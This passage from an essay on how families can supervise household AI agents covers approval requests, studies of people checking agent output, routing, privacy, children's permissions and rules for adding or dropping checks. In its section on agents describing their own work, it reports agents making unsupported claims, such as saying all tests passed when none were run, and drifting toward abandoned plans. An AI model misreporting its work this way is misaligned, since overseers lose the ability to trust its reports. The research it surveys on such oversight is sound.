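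Often only the parent can check the assumptions. The agent has a record of the March order, but the parent has seen that Leo's old shoes pinch. The agent should include only assumptions that could change the answer. It should also leave out the "unusual" line when nothing is unusual, because people stop noticing a line that is always there.

The same five points apply to actions that cost no money. For a message, the parent needs to see the exact wording and the recipients, since a summary such as "explains Leo's absence" could leave out that the message mentions his diagnosis. A calendar change takes up somebody's time, so the agent should name everyone whose day it affects.

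Coding agents present a similar problem. For each decision a user should verify, *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the decision itself, its effect, the choice to confirm and the smallest sufficient set of evidence. The paper's main experiments tested how well language models find such decisions in long records of software work. Those experiments didn't test whether people judge better when they receive the information in this form.

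### How well people check an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check what an agent has done. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that works in a web browser and shows its plan, its steps, screenshots and a final summary.

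In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family with two young children would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated it, and only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed. In another task, the agent's log listed three items added to a pizza order, but the basket contained only two, and the participant believed the log.

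Participants in this study also wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval, instead of only accepting or rejecting its proposal. The "change the size" button lets a parent do this.

The second study compared three ways to summarise the agent's work. A flowchart showed the steps in order. A short text linked its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The comparison is rough because participants used the designs on different tasks. They took longest with the specification.

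Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. That is a poor test of an answer, because an agent can follow sensible steps and still read the price from the wrong row. In He and colleagues' study, people also trusted neat plans more than they should have.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the best features into one interface and tested it on 12 new people. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the new interface for four and the ordinary display for the other four.

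| | Ordinary display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy was too small and uncertain to be meaningful. It came from two correct answers that people had wrongly rejected with the ordinary display. The paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. The better display helped people find errors faster, but they missed just as many and felt surer about the ones they missed.

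One possible reason is that the new interface put a green tick beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even when the claim was wrong. The researchers prepared these ticks by hand, but they followed the agent's own account. Many participants also opened the websites and did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

Parents would rarely check this thoroughly. At 221 seconds each, the household's 13 weekly requests would take about 48 minutes to check, compared with the 19.5 minutes estimated under its rules. The shoe order is much simpler to judge than a comparison of aquarium passes, but a parent who spends 30 seconds on a complicated booking could easily miss more than these participants did.

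### When the agent describes its own work

An approval request is partly a summary that the agent writes about itself. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with logs that automatically recorded every action in 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, the agent's final report referred to about one action in eleven.

The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims, so some omission is unavoidable, and a parent wouldn't want to read about every action anyway. Unsupported claims are more worrying. Nearly a third of the claims concerned outcomes, and the researchers found some with nothing in the log to support them. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had never run any.

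Reports also drifted towards the original plan when the agent had departed from it. If a household agent planned to book a hotel with free cancellation, found it full and booked another, a similar drift could lead the parent to believe that the second hotel also offered free cancellation. This is only an analogy, since all the sessions involved programming and the researchers compared broad types of action, not details like these.

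A product can reduce the problem by having ordinary software, rather than the agent, copy the total, the payee and the return policy from the checkout page and compare the payee with past payments. The agent then writes only the assumptions, which the parent should read as claims to check. After the purchase, the report should include the shop's order number or confirmation, because "I ordered the shoes" might only mean that the agent pressed a button.

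### Seeing only what the agent picked

Even an accurate request can leave out something on the page that would have changed the parent's mind. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* tested this with 16 dark patterns, designs such as pre-ticked boxes and false deadlines that push people into choices they might not otherwise make. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised eight others by watching recordings of Operator, the early OpenAI agent. They could pause the video, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping it.

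Participants supervising an agent avoided the manipulation more often than participants working alone for ten of the 16 designs, equally often for four and less often for two. (The paper's text gives 14 improvements, but its data table shows four of those were ties.) Avoidance rose from 33% to 80% for harmful default settings, but fell from 40% to 25% for pages that made an optional registration look compulsory. Each percentage comes from only about a dozen people.

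Much of the improvement came from participants stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. They often avoided a trick this way without recognising it. In a home, the same caution would protect the family, but the agent would not buy the shoes.

Supervision also narrowed people's attention to the path the agent chose. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did alone. The difference is small, but their comments help explain it. Several looked only at the product the agent selected. One accepted its choice of bin bags and later realised, when they returned to the website, that the bags might be a smaller size. Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent made its choices, and one assumed it had bought the cheapest product.

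Participants were frustrated that Operator chose among valid products without them, and one suggested that the agent show its top three options before asking for confirmation. The agent should do this when the choice depends on taste or the options differ in an important way, but a family wouldn't want three options for every carton of milk. For the shoes, the agent gives its reason for choosing this pair and lets the parent see two others.

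The request should also list any extras, subscriptions or data sharing that the page includes by default. In an earlier part of the study, two agents noticed a ticked box that shared the user's information and left it ticked. Those were 2025 models, so newer ones may do better. Participants examined the agent's actions closely when it explicitly asked them to confirm, which suggests that a well-placed question is more useful than a live view of the agent clicking. However, they were spending fictional money on websites built for the experiment.

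### Who already does this work at home

Even the best-written request adds to somebody's work. The sociologist Daminger (2019), in *The Cognitive Dimension of Household Labor*, interviewed both partners in 35 couples about the mental work of running a home, which she divides into anticipating needs, identifying ways to meet them, deciding, and monitoring progress. She compares this work to project management in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Research about cognitive labor by Allison Daminger featured in ABC news* (2026).

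When Leo needs new shoes, a parent notices that the old pair pinches, looks for new ones, chooses a pair and later makes sure they have arrived and fit. An agent can take over the search. It may also help anticipate a need that appears in an email, such as walking boots for a school trip, but it can't see Leo limping. The parent still has to choose the shoes and make sure they arrive and fit, and now has to check the agent's work too.

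Women took on most of this mental work in 80% of the different-sex couples Daminger interviewed, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They did more of the anticipating and monitoring in particular. Weeks and Ruppanner (2024) cite several other studies in which women did more of this work. Behavioral Scientist's *How Couples Share “Cognitive Labor” and Why it Matters* points out that there is no agreement on exactly which activities count. The 80% is therefore specific to Daminger's definition and sample. If an agent mainly removes the searching and sends its requests to the person who already runs the home, that person keeps much of the work that was unequally shared.

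Keeping the agent running also takes work. *Home Maintainer, Guardian or Companion?* (Martens, Vanden Abeele and De Wolf, 2025) discusses "digital housekeeping", such as installing apps, setting up devices and updating them. For an agent, this would include connecting accounts, revising rules and keeping the calendar accurate.

If one adult answers all 13 requests and also spends 20 minutes a week on digital housekeeping, that adult gains 35.5 minutes from the agent and the other gains 75. Splitting these two jobs between them may look fairer, but then one adult has to answer requests produced by rules the other wrote.

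Research on smart homes suggests that this risk is realistic. *Who's In Control?* (Geeng and Roesner, 2019) found that the person who installed the devices had an outsized role in choosing, controlling and fixing them. *We Just Use What They Give Us* (Koshy, Park and colleagues, 2021) calls the people who add new functions to the home "pilots" and the others "passengers". A passenger may be unable to change an annoying schedule for smart lights, but a passenger in a home with an agent may discover that it has moved their appointment or written to the school on the family's behalf.

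Control isn't always concentrated in this way. Martens and colleagues cite research which found that in many homes, everyone who wanted control of the technology had it. They also describe families that divided chores differently after automating some. An agent could prompt a similar discussion, but the family has to have it. At a minimum, both adults should be able to see the standing rules, pause the agent and answer requests about their own time.

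### Four ways to route requests

A family can send all requests to one manager, divide them by area of life, ask whoever is free, or require both adults to approve large actions. Each tends to fail in a different way.

| Routing rule | Main advantage | Likely failure | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One manager | Everyone knows who will answer | The manager is overloaded and others have no say | Take turns, and ask other people about their own affairs |
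| By area | Each adult knows the usual prices and people | Some actions cross areas, or the responsible adult is away | Name a stand-in for each area |
| Whoever is free | Quick answers | Both approve, or each assumes the other has checked | One shared request that closes on both phones |
| Both adults above a set sum | A second look at expensive mistakes | Each relies on the other, and surprises leak out | Hide the first answer until the second arrives |

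Asking whoever is free favours the person who answers fastest. Suppose one adult catches 80% of wrong proposals but usually replies after an hour, while the other catches 30% and replies within minutes. The second adult will then check most of the family's requests. Also, if both adults have asked the agent to buy shoes for Leo and each approves a purchase, he gets two pairs. To prevent this, the agent should combine the two tasks, record who answered and withdraw the request from the other adult's phone.

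When the agent asks two people and neither replies, it's harder to tell why, because each may have seen the request and left it for the other. The agent can avoid this by asking one person first and turning to the stand-in only if that person hasn't replied by the latest safe time.

Requiring both adults to approve can catch more mistakes, if they really check independently. With catch rates of *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub>, their combined catch rate is

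$$q_{\text{both}} = 1 - (1-q_1)(1-q_2).$$

If two adults each independently catch 80% of errors, together they catch 96%. For a $900 flight with a 3% chance of error, the second adult prevents an average loss of 0.16 × $27, or about $4.32, and spends attention worth 75 cents. For a $60 order with a 5% chance of error, the second check prevents an average loss of only 48 cents, which is less than the attention is worth. At a 3% chance of error, a second approval is worthwhile when the potential loss is more than about $156.

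These gains disappear if the adults rely on each other. If sharing the job lowers each person's catch rate from 80% to 50%, together they catch 75%, which is less than one attentive adult would catch alone. Each would need to catch about 55% for the pair to match that adult. They may also both miss the same thing, such as a wrong date copied into both requests. The family could make one adult responsible for the dates and the other for the price and cancellation terms. They would lose the double check, but neither could assume that the other had covered their part.

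Dividing requests by area is probably the best starting point for the example household. One adult could handle groceries, other purchases and messages, which produce seven requests a week, while the other handles bills, the calendar, travel and private information, which produce six. The agent would still ask each adult before committing that adult's time. If both weekly travel bookings were large enough to need two approvals, the household would give 15 answers a week instead of 13, which would take three more minutes.

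The arrangement should be easy to change when an adult travels for work or falls ill. In *Control in Context*, Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues (2026) recommend that smart-home systems let people move flexibly between control schemes and make switching easier. A family might use one manager during the summer holidays and return to separate areas when school starts.

### Requests that reveal secrets

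A request can do harm if the wrong person sees it. If one adult asks the agent to buy earrings as an anniversary present, an approval request sent to both partners spoils the surprise. A notification on the kitchen tablet could reveal a teenager's medical appointment.

Luria, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Social Boundaries for Personal Agents in the Interpersonal Space of the Home*, discussed such problems with 54 people from 18 families in Pittsburgh, using illustrated stories about a voice assistant that knew about everyone's personal affairs. Families agreed that the agent shouldn't mention a child's surprise party while the child was in the room, but they struggled with how it should handle secrets between family members. One child thought a personal agent should be loyal to its owner, but wasn't sure what a family's agent should do.

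In *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety*, Wen, Liu and Yao (2025) interviewed 13 pairs of parents and teenagers and held design sessions with them. The families preferred several agents with different roles, such as a household manager, a tutor and a counsellor, and wanted clear privacy boundaries between them. The researchers propose separate memories, consent before one agent shares information with another, and selective sharing. An agent that books a counselling session could then tell the household manager agent only that the teenager is busy at four o'clock.

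These studies are good evidence of what families worry about, but their participants were responding to imagined agents. Neither study shows whether separate memories would keep a secret in ordinary use, when a joint bank statement or a delivery box can also reveal it.

By default, the agent should send a request only to the person who started the task and anyone whose agreement it needs. If one adult wants to buy a present above the joint spending limit, the other could approve the amount without seeing the item. People outside the home should also receive only the information they need. If the agent asks a grandmother to collect the children, she needs the time and place but not the parents' whole calendar. One parent in the study by Luria and colleagues wanted the agent to give her mother-in-law only limited information about when she was available.

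A rule that both adults must approve large payments can prevent a mistaken flight booking, but it should cover shared money only. If it included personal accounts, each partner could watch and block the other's spending, and one could use the rule to control the other. Martens and colleagues note that people often regard monitoring a partner as a form of intimate partner violence, even though they may regard similar monitoring of a child as care.

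### What children may approve

Children can answer some requests better than their parents can. Leo knows whether the shoes pinch and which friend he wants to sit with on the school trip. But a child who can choose a colour may not understand a subscription, and parents remain responsible for the family's money.

In Luria and colleagues' discussions, children aged 12 to 14 overwhelmingly accepted that parents should have more access and control. Those aged 15 and over were more likely to want the same permissions as adults. Parents also expected permissions to change as children grew up. Their parents' presence may have made the children more agreeable, although the researchers report that the children often contradicted the adults.

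The table suggests how a family could apply this. The division is a judgement, and neither study included children under 12.

| Age | Can approve alone | Needs a parent's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Under 12 | Choices among options a parent has already accepted, such as the colour of the shoes | All spending, messages, bookings and sharing of private information |
| 12 to 14 | Small purchases from their own allowance at shops the parents have chosen | New shops, subscriptions, travel and messages to the school |
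| 15 and over | Their own calendar, messages in their own name and purchases within their own budget | Family money, contracts, identity documents and changes to other people's plans |

The agent may need to ask both the child and a parent before sharing the child's private information. For example, it could tell Leo's class teacher about his diagnosis only if he and a parent both agree. The family would need an exception for safety, such as telling the organiser of a school trip about a severe allergy. Almost everyone in Luria and colleagues' study wanted the agent to alert parents in an emergency, but they disagreed about what counted as one, so the family should agree on some examples in advance.

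Parents' access to the child's requests also needs a limit. Parents told Luria and colleagues that they didn't want to know everything, but would be tempted to look if they could. The researchers suggest that limiting access may be the best design. For an older teenager, parents could see whether spending is within budget without seeing each purchase.

The product also has to check who is answering. One family in the study by Wen and colleagues imagined an agent that would warn the mother if her child used her shopping account to buy beer. The shop would have only an order from an adult's account, with no sign that a child had placed it. An agent that accepts any "yes" typed on the mother's phone would also mistake the child for her. Children therefore need their own accounts with enforced spending limits, and an adult's approval should require a fingerprint or another check that the child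 can't easily pass.

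## Checking that supervision works and adjusting it

The example household now has rules, a daily digest and two adults who answer 13 requests a week between them. After a few months, the adults will want to know whether this supervision prevents mistakes. They can't judge that from their approval rate alone, because careful and careless reviewers can approve nearly the same share of requests.

### What a family can count

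A product could show a family six simple measures. Each can mislead if the family reads it alone.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a week | Whether the load is one the family can keep up | Whether anyone reads the requests |
| Answer time | Answers too quick to have involved reading | Whether a slow answer meant careful thought or a phone left in another room |
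| Share rejected or edited | Whether people are willing to change a proposal | How many wrong proposals they approved |
| Errors found later | Mistakes that got past the check | Mistakes that nobody ever notices |
| Requests left unanswered | Bad timing, overload or the wrong recipient | Whether the person disagreed or never saw the message |
| Requests switched off | Which requests people found not worth answering | Whether they made a sensible rule or gave up |

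*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks classify an agent by its approval log as well as its settings. If reviewers take time over requests and sometimes edit or reject them, the bank can say that people approve the agent's important actions. If reviewers accept everything without checking, the bank should treat the agent as more autonomous, even though the software still stops for approval each time. The same applies to a family that approves every grocery request without reading it.

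Answer times are most useful for spotting approvals given too quickly for the parent to have read the whole request. The request for Leo's shoes takes nearly 20 seconds to read, so a parent who approves it two seconds after opening it can't have read it all. The product should start timing when the parent opens the message, not when the agent sends it. But Hsu and colleagues say it's still an open question which patterns in a log show careful review, so a family shouldn't treat any number of seconds as proof of it.

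The family can also roughly estimate its catch rate by combining two of the measures. If the adults correct six wrong proposals in three months and discover two more mistakes afterwards, they caught six of the eight known errors, or 75%. The true rate is probably lower, since some mistakes go unnoticed, and eight errors are too few for a precise figure.

### Seeded test requests

A seeded test request is a deliberately wrong proposal that the software mixes in with the real ones and blocks even if the person approves it. It directly measures the share of wrong proposals that the person catches. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, which produced the 13.6% figure, used this method. Hsu and colleagues recommend such tests for banks, which they call "habituation testing", but their paper is a working draft and reports no results.

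For the example household, a test might be a proposal to buy Leo's shoes in size 1 instead of size 3. One test a month, at 1.5 minutes each, would take the parents only 18 minutes a year, but it would provide very little information about how often they catch errors. If they caught nine of the 12 tests, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate would run from about 43% to 95%. Measuring a catch rate of around 80% to within ten percentage points would take about 61 tests, or more than five years at that pace.

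The loss of trust could matter more than the time the tests take. A parent who knows that some requests are fake may approve a suspicious bill, assuming the software will block it. They may also act on a test outside the app, for instance by phoning the school about a trip that was never cancelled. A partner could also use the results against them in an argument. Hsu and colleagues say such tests need labour protections and safeguards against punitive misuse, but couples have no personnel department to provide these.

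However, tests may improve attention as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues found that mixing known targets into a visual search, with feedback, helped people find rare targets. If tests have the same effect here, a parent's test results would overstate how well they do when the tests stop.

None of the experiments described so far planted false requests in a family's own agent. The phone study by Vance and colleagues comes closest, but its participants were students doing coursework. For most families, checking past purchases is probably a better use of time than running such tests. A family that wants tests anyway could limit them to payments and have the product explain each one as soon as the parent answers. Only the person tested should see the result.

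### Better-targeted supervision or habit?

Supervision also changes as people get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) describes this change in Claude Code, which at the time required manual approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in more than 40%.

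Interruptions rose too. People with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. (A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it stops.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users who approve every action can redirect the agent at each approval, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. Data from the company's own staff suggest that less intervention needn't mean worse results. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. However, Claude itself judged whether the tasks had succeeded.

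The same data could also mean that people tire of requests, turn them off and interrupt more for unrelated reasons. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some newcomers may not have changed the default yet. In its breakdown of interruptions, only 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% applied equally to experienced users, they would be supplying context or corrections in about 3% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even these users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening.

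The comparison may also partly reflect differences between the people compared. It covers only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the publication date had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

To separate the two explanations, we would need to know which turns went wrong. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in 10% of turns. One user interrupts 70% of the bad turns and about 2% of the good ones, while another interrupts 9% of both. Both users interrupt about 9% of all turns, but only the first supervises effectively. Researchers could follow the same people over time, on tasks of similar difficulty, and see whether their interruptions increasingly fall on the bad turns. They could also assign the default setting at random to find out how much of the rise in auto-approval comes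 from people changing a default they disliked.

Even if Anthropic is right about programmers, its explanation may not apply to parents. A programmer can watch the agent work and run the code to check that it works, whereas a household agent may book a hotel while both adults are at work. Parents could easily switch to auto-approval as programmers do, without being there to interrupt.

### Why people stop monitoring a reliable system

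Automation complacency is a decline in how closely people monitor a system that usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of it and concluded that attention plays the central role. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the ones they do by hand compete for attention with the automated one.

A parent making dinner has to watch the pan, or the food burns. If they ignore a grocery order that has been right for 40 weeks, almost always nothing goes wrong. Watching the pan instead of the order is therefore sensible on most evenings, but it is hard to notice the evening when the order needs attention. Unlike habituation, complacency doesn't depend on a message looking familiar. A complacent parent might overlook even a request with a new design because they trust the agent and are busy with something else.

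Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both beginners and experts, and report that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also report that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, in which people rely too heavily on a system's advice. People with this bias may miss a problem the system didn't flag, or follow a wrong recommendation. It affects teams as well as individuals. The example household therefore can't expect much from a promise to read more carefully, or from adding a second adult who trusts the agent just as much.

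A more promising way to prevent complacency is to have the person do the work themselves now and then. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which simulates how people perform alongside automated systems, describes this method as well established. In a family, a parent could do the grocery order by hand every couple of months, and might notice that a price has risen or that nobody eats the yoghurt any more. The research concerned operators of automated systems, though, so the right interval for a household is a guess.

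### When to drop an approval point

If people's attention fades while the agent performs well, the agent should eventually stop making some requests. Suppose a parent has reviewed 60 orders and found no errors. If the parent catches every error and the agent's error rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)<sup>60</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/60, so the upper bound on the error rate at the 95% confidence level is about 5%.

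A parent who misses some errors learns less. With a catch rate of *q*, they find an error in a share *pq* of the orders, so after *n* clean reviews the upper bound is roughly

$$p_{\max} = \frac{3}{nq}.$$

If a parent who catches 80% of errors finds none in 60 reviews, the upper bound on the share of orders the agent gets wrong is about 6%. If the parent catches only 13.6% of errors, as the paid testers did, the same result gives an upper bound of about 37%.

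We can combine this with the earlier rule that a request is worth sending only if *p* × *L* × *q* is greater than *c*, where *L* is the loss from a mistake and *c* the cost of asking. The family can be fairly confident that a request isn't worth sending once the upper bound on *p* is no higher than *c*/(*qL*). That happens when

$$n \geq \frac{3L}{c}.$$

At 75 cents a request, this means four clean reviews for every dollar that a mistake would cost.

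| Action | Loss from a mistake | Clean reviews needed |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery substitution | $4 | 16 |
| Order the family can return | $15 | 60 |
| Order it can't return | $60 | 240 |
| Non-refundable flight | $900 | 3,600 |

The catch rate cancels out because inattention reduces the strength of the evidence and the value of asking by the same factor. A careless parent can therefore also stop having the agent ask about returnable orders after 60 clean reviews, but because asking was achieving little, not because the agent has proved reliable. At an error rate of 37%, the agent would still be costing the family about $5.50 an order, so the family needs another way to find out how often it makes mistakes.

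The outcome of a purchase is better evidence than the parent's approval. Somebody opens the parcel, Leo tries on the shoes, and the family keeps or returns them. If these events reveal 95% of wrong orders, 60 orders without a problem give an upper bound of about 5% on the agent's error rate, even if the parent approved them carelessly. The family can also gather this evidence from orders the agent placed without asking. It should count an order as correct only after the shoes have been worn, and it should count any wrong proposals that a parent stopped as errors.

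Some other mistakes are much harder to detect from outcomes. The family may never find out that a cheaper fare was available or that the agent gave a shop a child's date of birth. To catch these mistakes, the family has to check the record of what the agent paid and disclosed, or keep the approval point. The calculation also assumes that the orders are alike, so 60 correct milk orders are not evidence that the agent will order shoes correctly.

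### When to restore one

An agent's clean record is evidence only for the conditions in which it was earned. Hsu and colleagues propose that banks list in advance the changes that cancel an agent's assurance, such as a new model, access to more consequential actions or the removal of an important control. In their two worked examples, the assurance lasts one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. A household can make a shorter list of the same kind.

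| Change | Why the old record may not apply | What the agent asks about again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | A different model produced the record | The next ten purchases, and the first message and calendar change |
| New shop or payee | The family has no experience of its prices, returns or account details | The first payment |
| Larger sum | A mistake would cost more than the record justifies | Each order above the previous limit |
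| A mistake | The error rate may be higher than the family thought | That kind of action, until the record recovers |

Checking ten purchases in a row after a new model version can detect a serious deterioration but not a slight one, because ten correct purchases rule out only error rates above about 26%. The household's agent makes about 14 purchases a week and normally asks about three of them. Checking ten in a row would raise that week's total requests from 13 to about 21, which is tolerable if done only occasionally.

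The family may not know that the model has changed, so the product should announce it. The vendor may also change the default form of supervision. When Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code, it kept any default that users had set explicitly. A family that wants manual approval should therefore choose it in the settings, even if it is already the default.

A good record still counts after a single mistake. If the parent finds one error in 61 reviews of returnable orders, the upper bound on the agent's error rate, assuming an attentive reviewer, rises from about 5% to almost 8%. The family would need about 34 more clean reviews to bring it back to about 5% and let the agent stop asking. Until then, the agent should ask only about the kind of action that went wrong. If it buys the wrong size of trainers, it should ask about shoes, not about every purchase. If a mistake hurts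 somebody, such as a message that reveals Leo's diagnosis, the family is justified in having the agent ask for as long as they want, even after the upper bound has fallen back to 5%.

Every restored approval point needs an end date or a target number of clean reviews. Otherwise, requests accumulate after each incident until the family stops reading them. "Allow" rules can expire too. Hsu and colleagues mention automatically withdrawing an agent's assurance after a set number of days unless someone renews it based on new evidence. The start of the school year is a natural expiry date for a family's rules, since shoe sizes, timetables and teachers have changed.

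### A ten-minute monthly review

The example household gets about 56 requests a month. In the invented month reviewed below, the adults approved 49 requests unchanged, edited or rejected four, and left three unanswered.

| Minutes | What to look at | What the family finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Requests, very quick answers and unanswered requests | All three unanswered requests arrived during the school run | Moves that half-hour to the digest |
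| 3 | Returns, refunds, missed appointments and complaints | A parent approved the wrong trainers in three seconds, and the family sent them back | Has the agent put the size first in every request for shoes |
| 2 | Two actions picked at random, compared with the receipt or the sent message | Both are correct | Nothing |
| 1 | New model versions, changed settings and requests switched off | The vendor released a new model last week | Restores approval for the next ten purchases |
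| 2 | One rule to loosen and one to tighten | Sixteen grocery substitutions in a row were fine | Lets the agent make substitutions worth up to $4 without asking |

The random check should include actions the agent took without asking, because approvals give no information about them. The adults should also check who answered the requests. If one of them answered 45 of the 56, they may want to divide the areas differently before changing any rules.

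The adults can take turns doing the review, as long as each tells the other about any rule they change. The review then takes two hours a year in total, worth 60 dollars at the household's rate, which is as much as the family loses on one wrong order it can't return.
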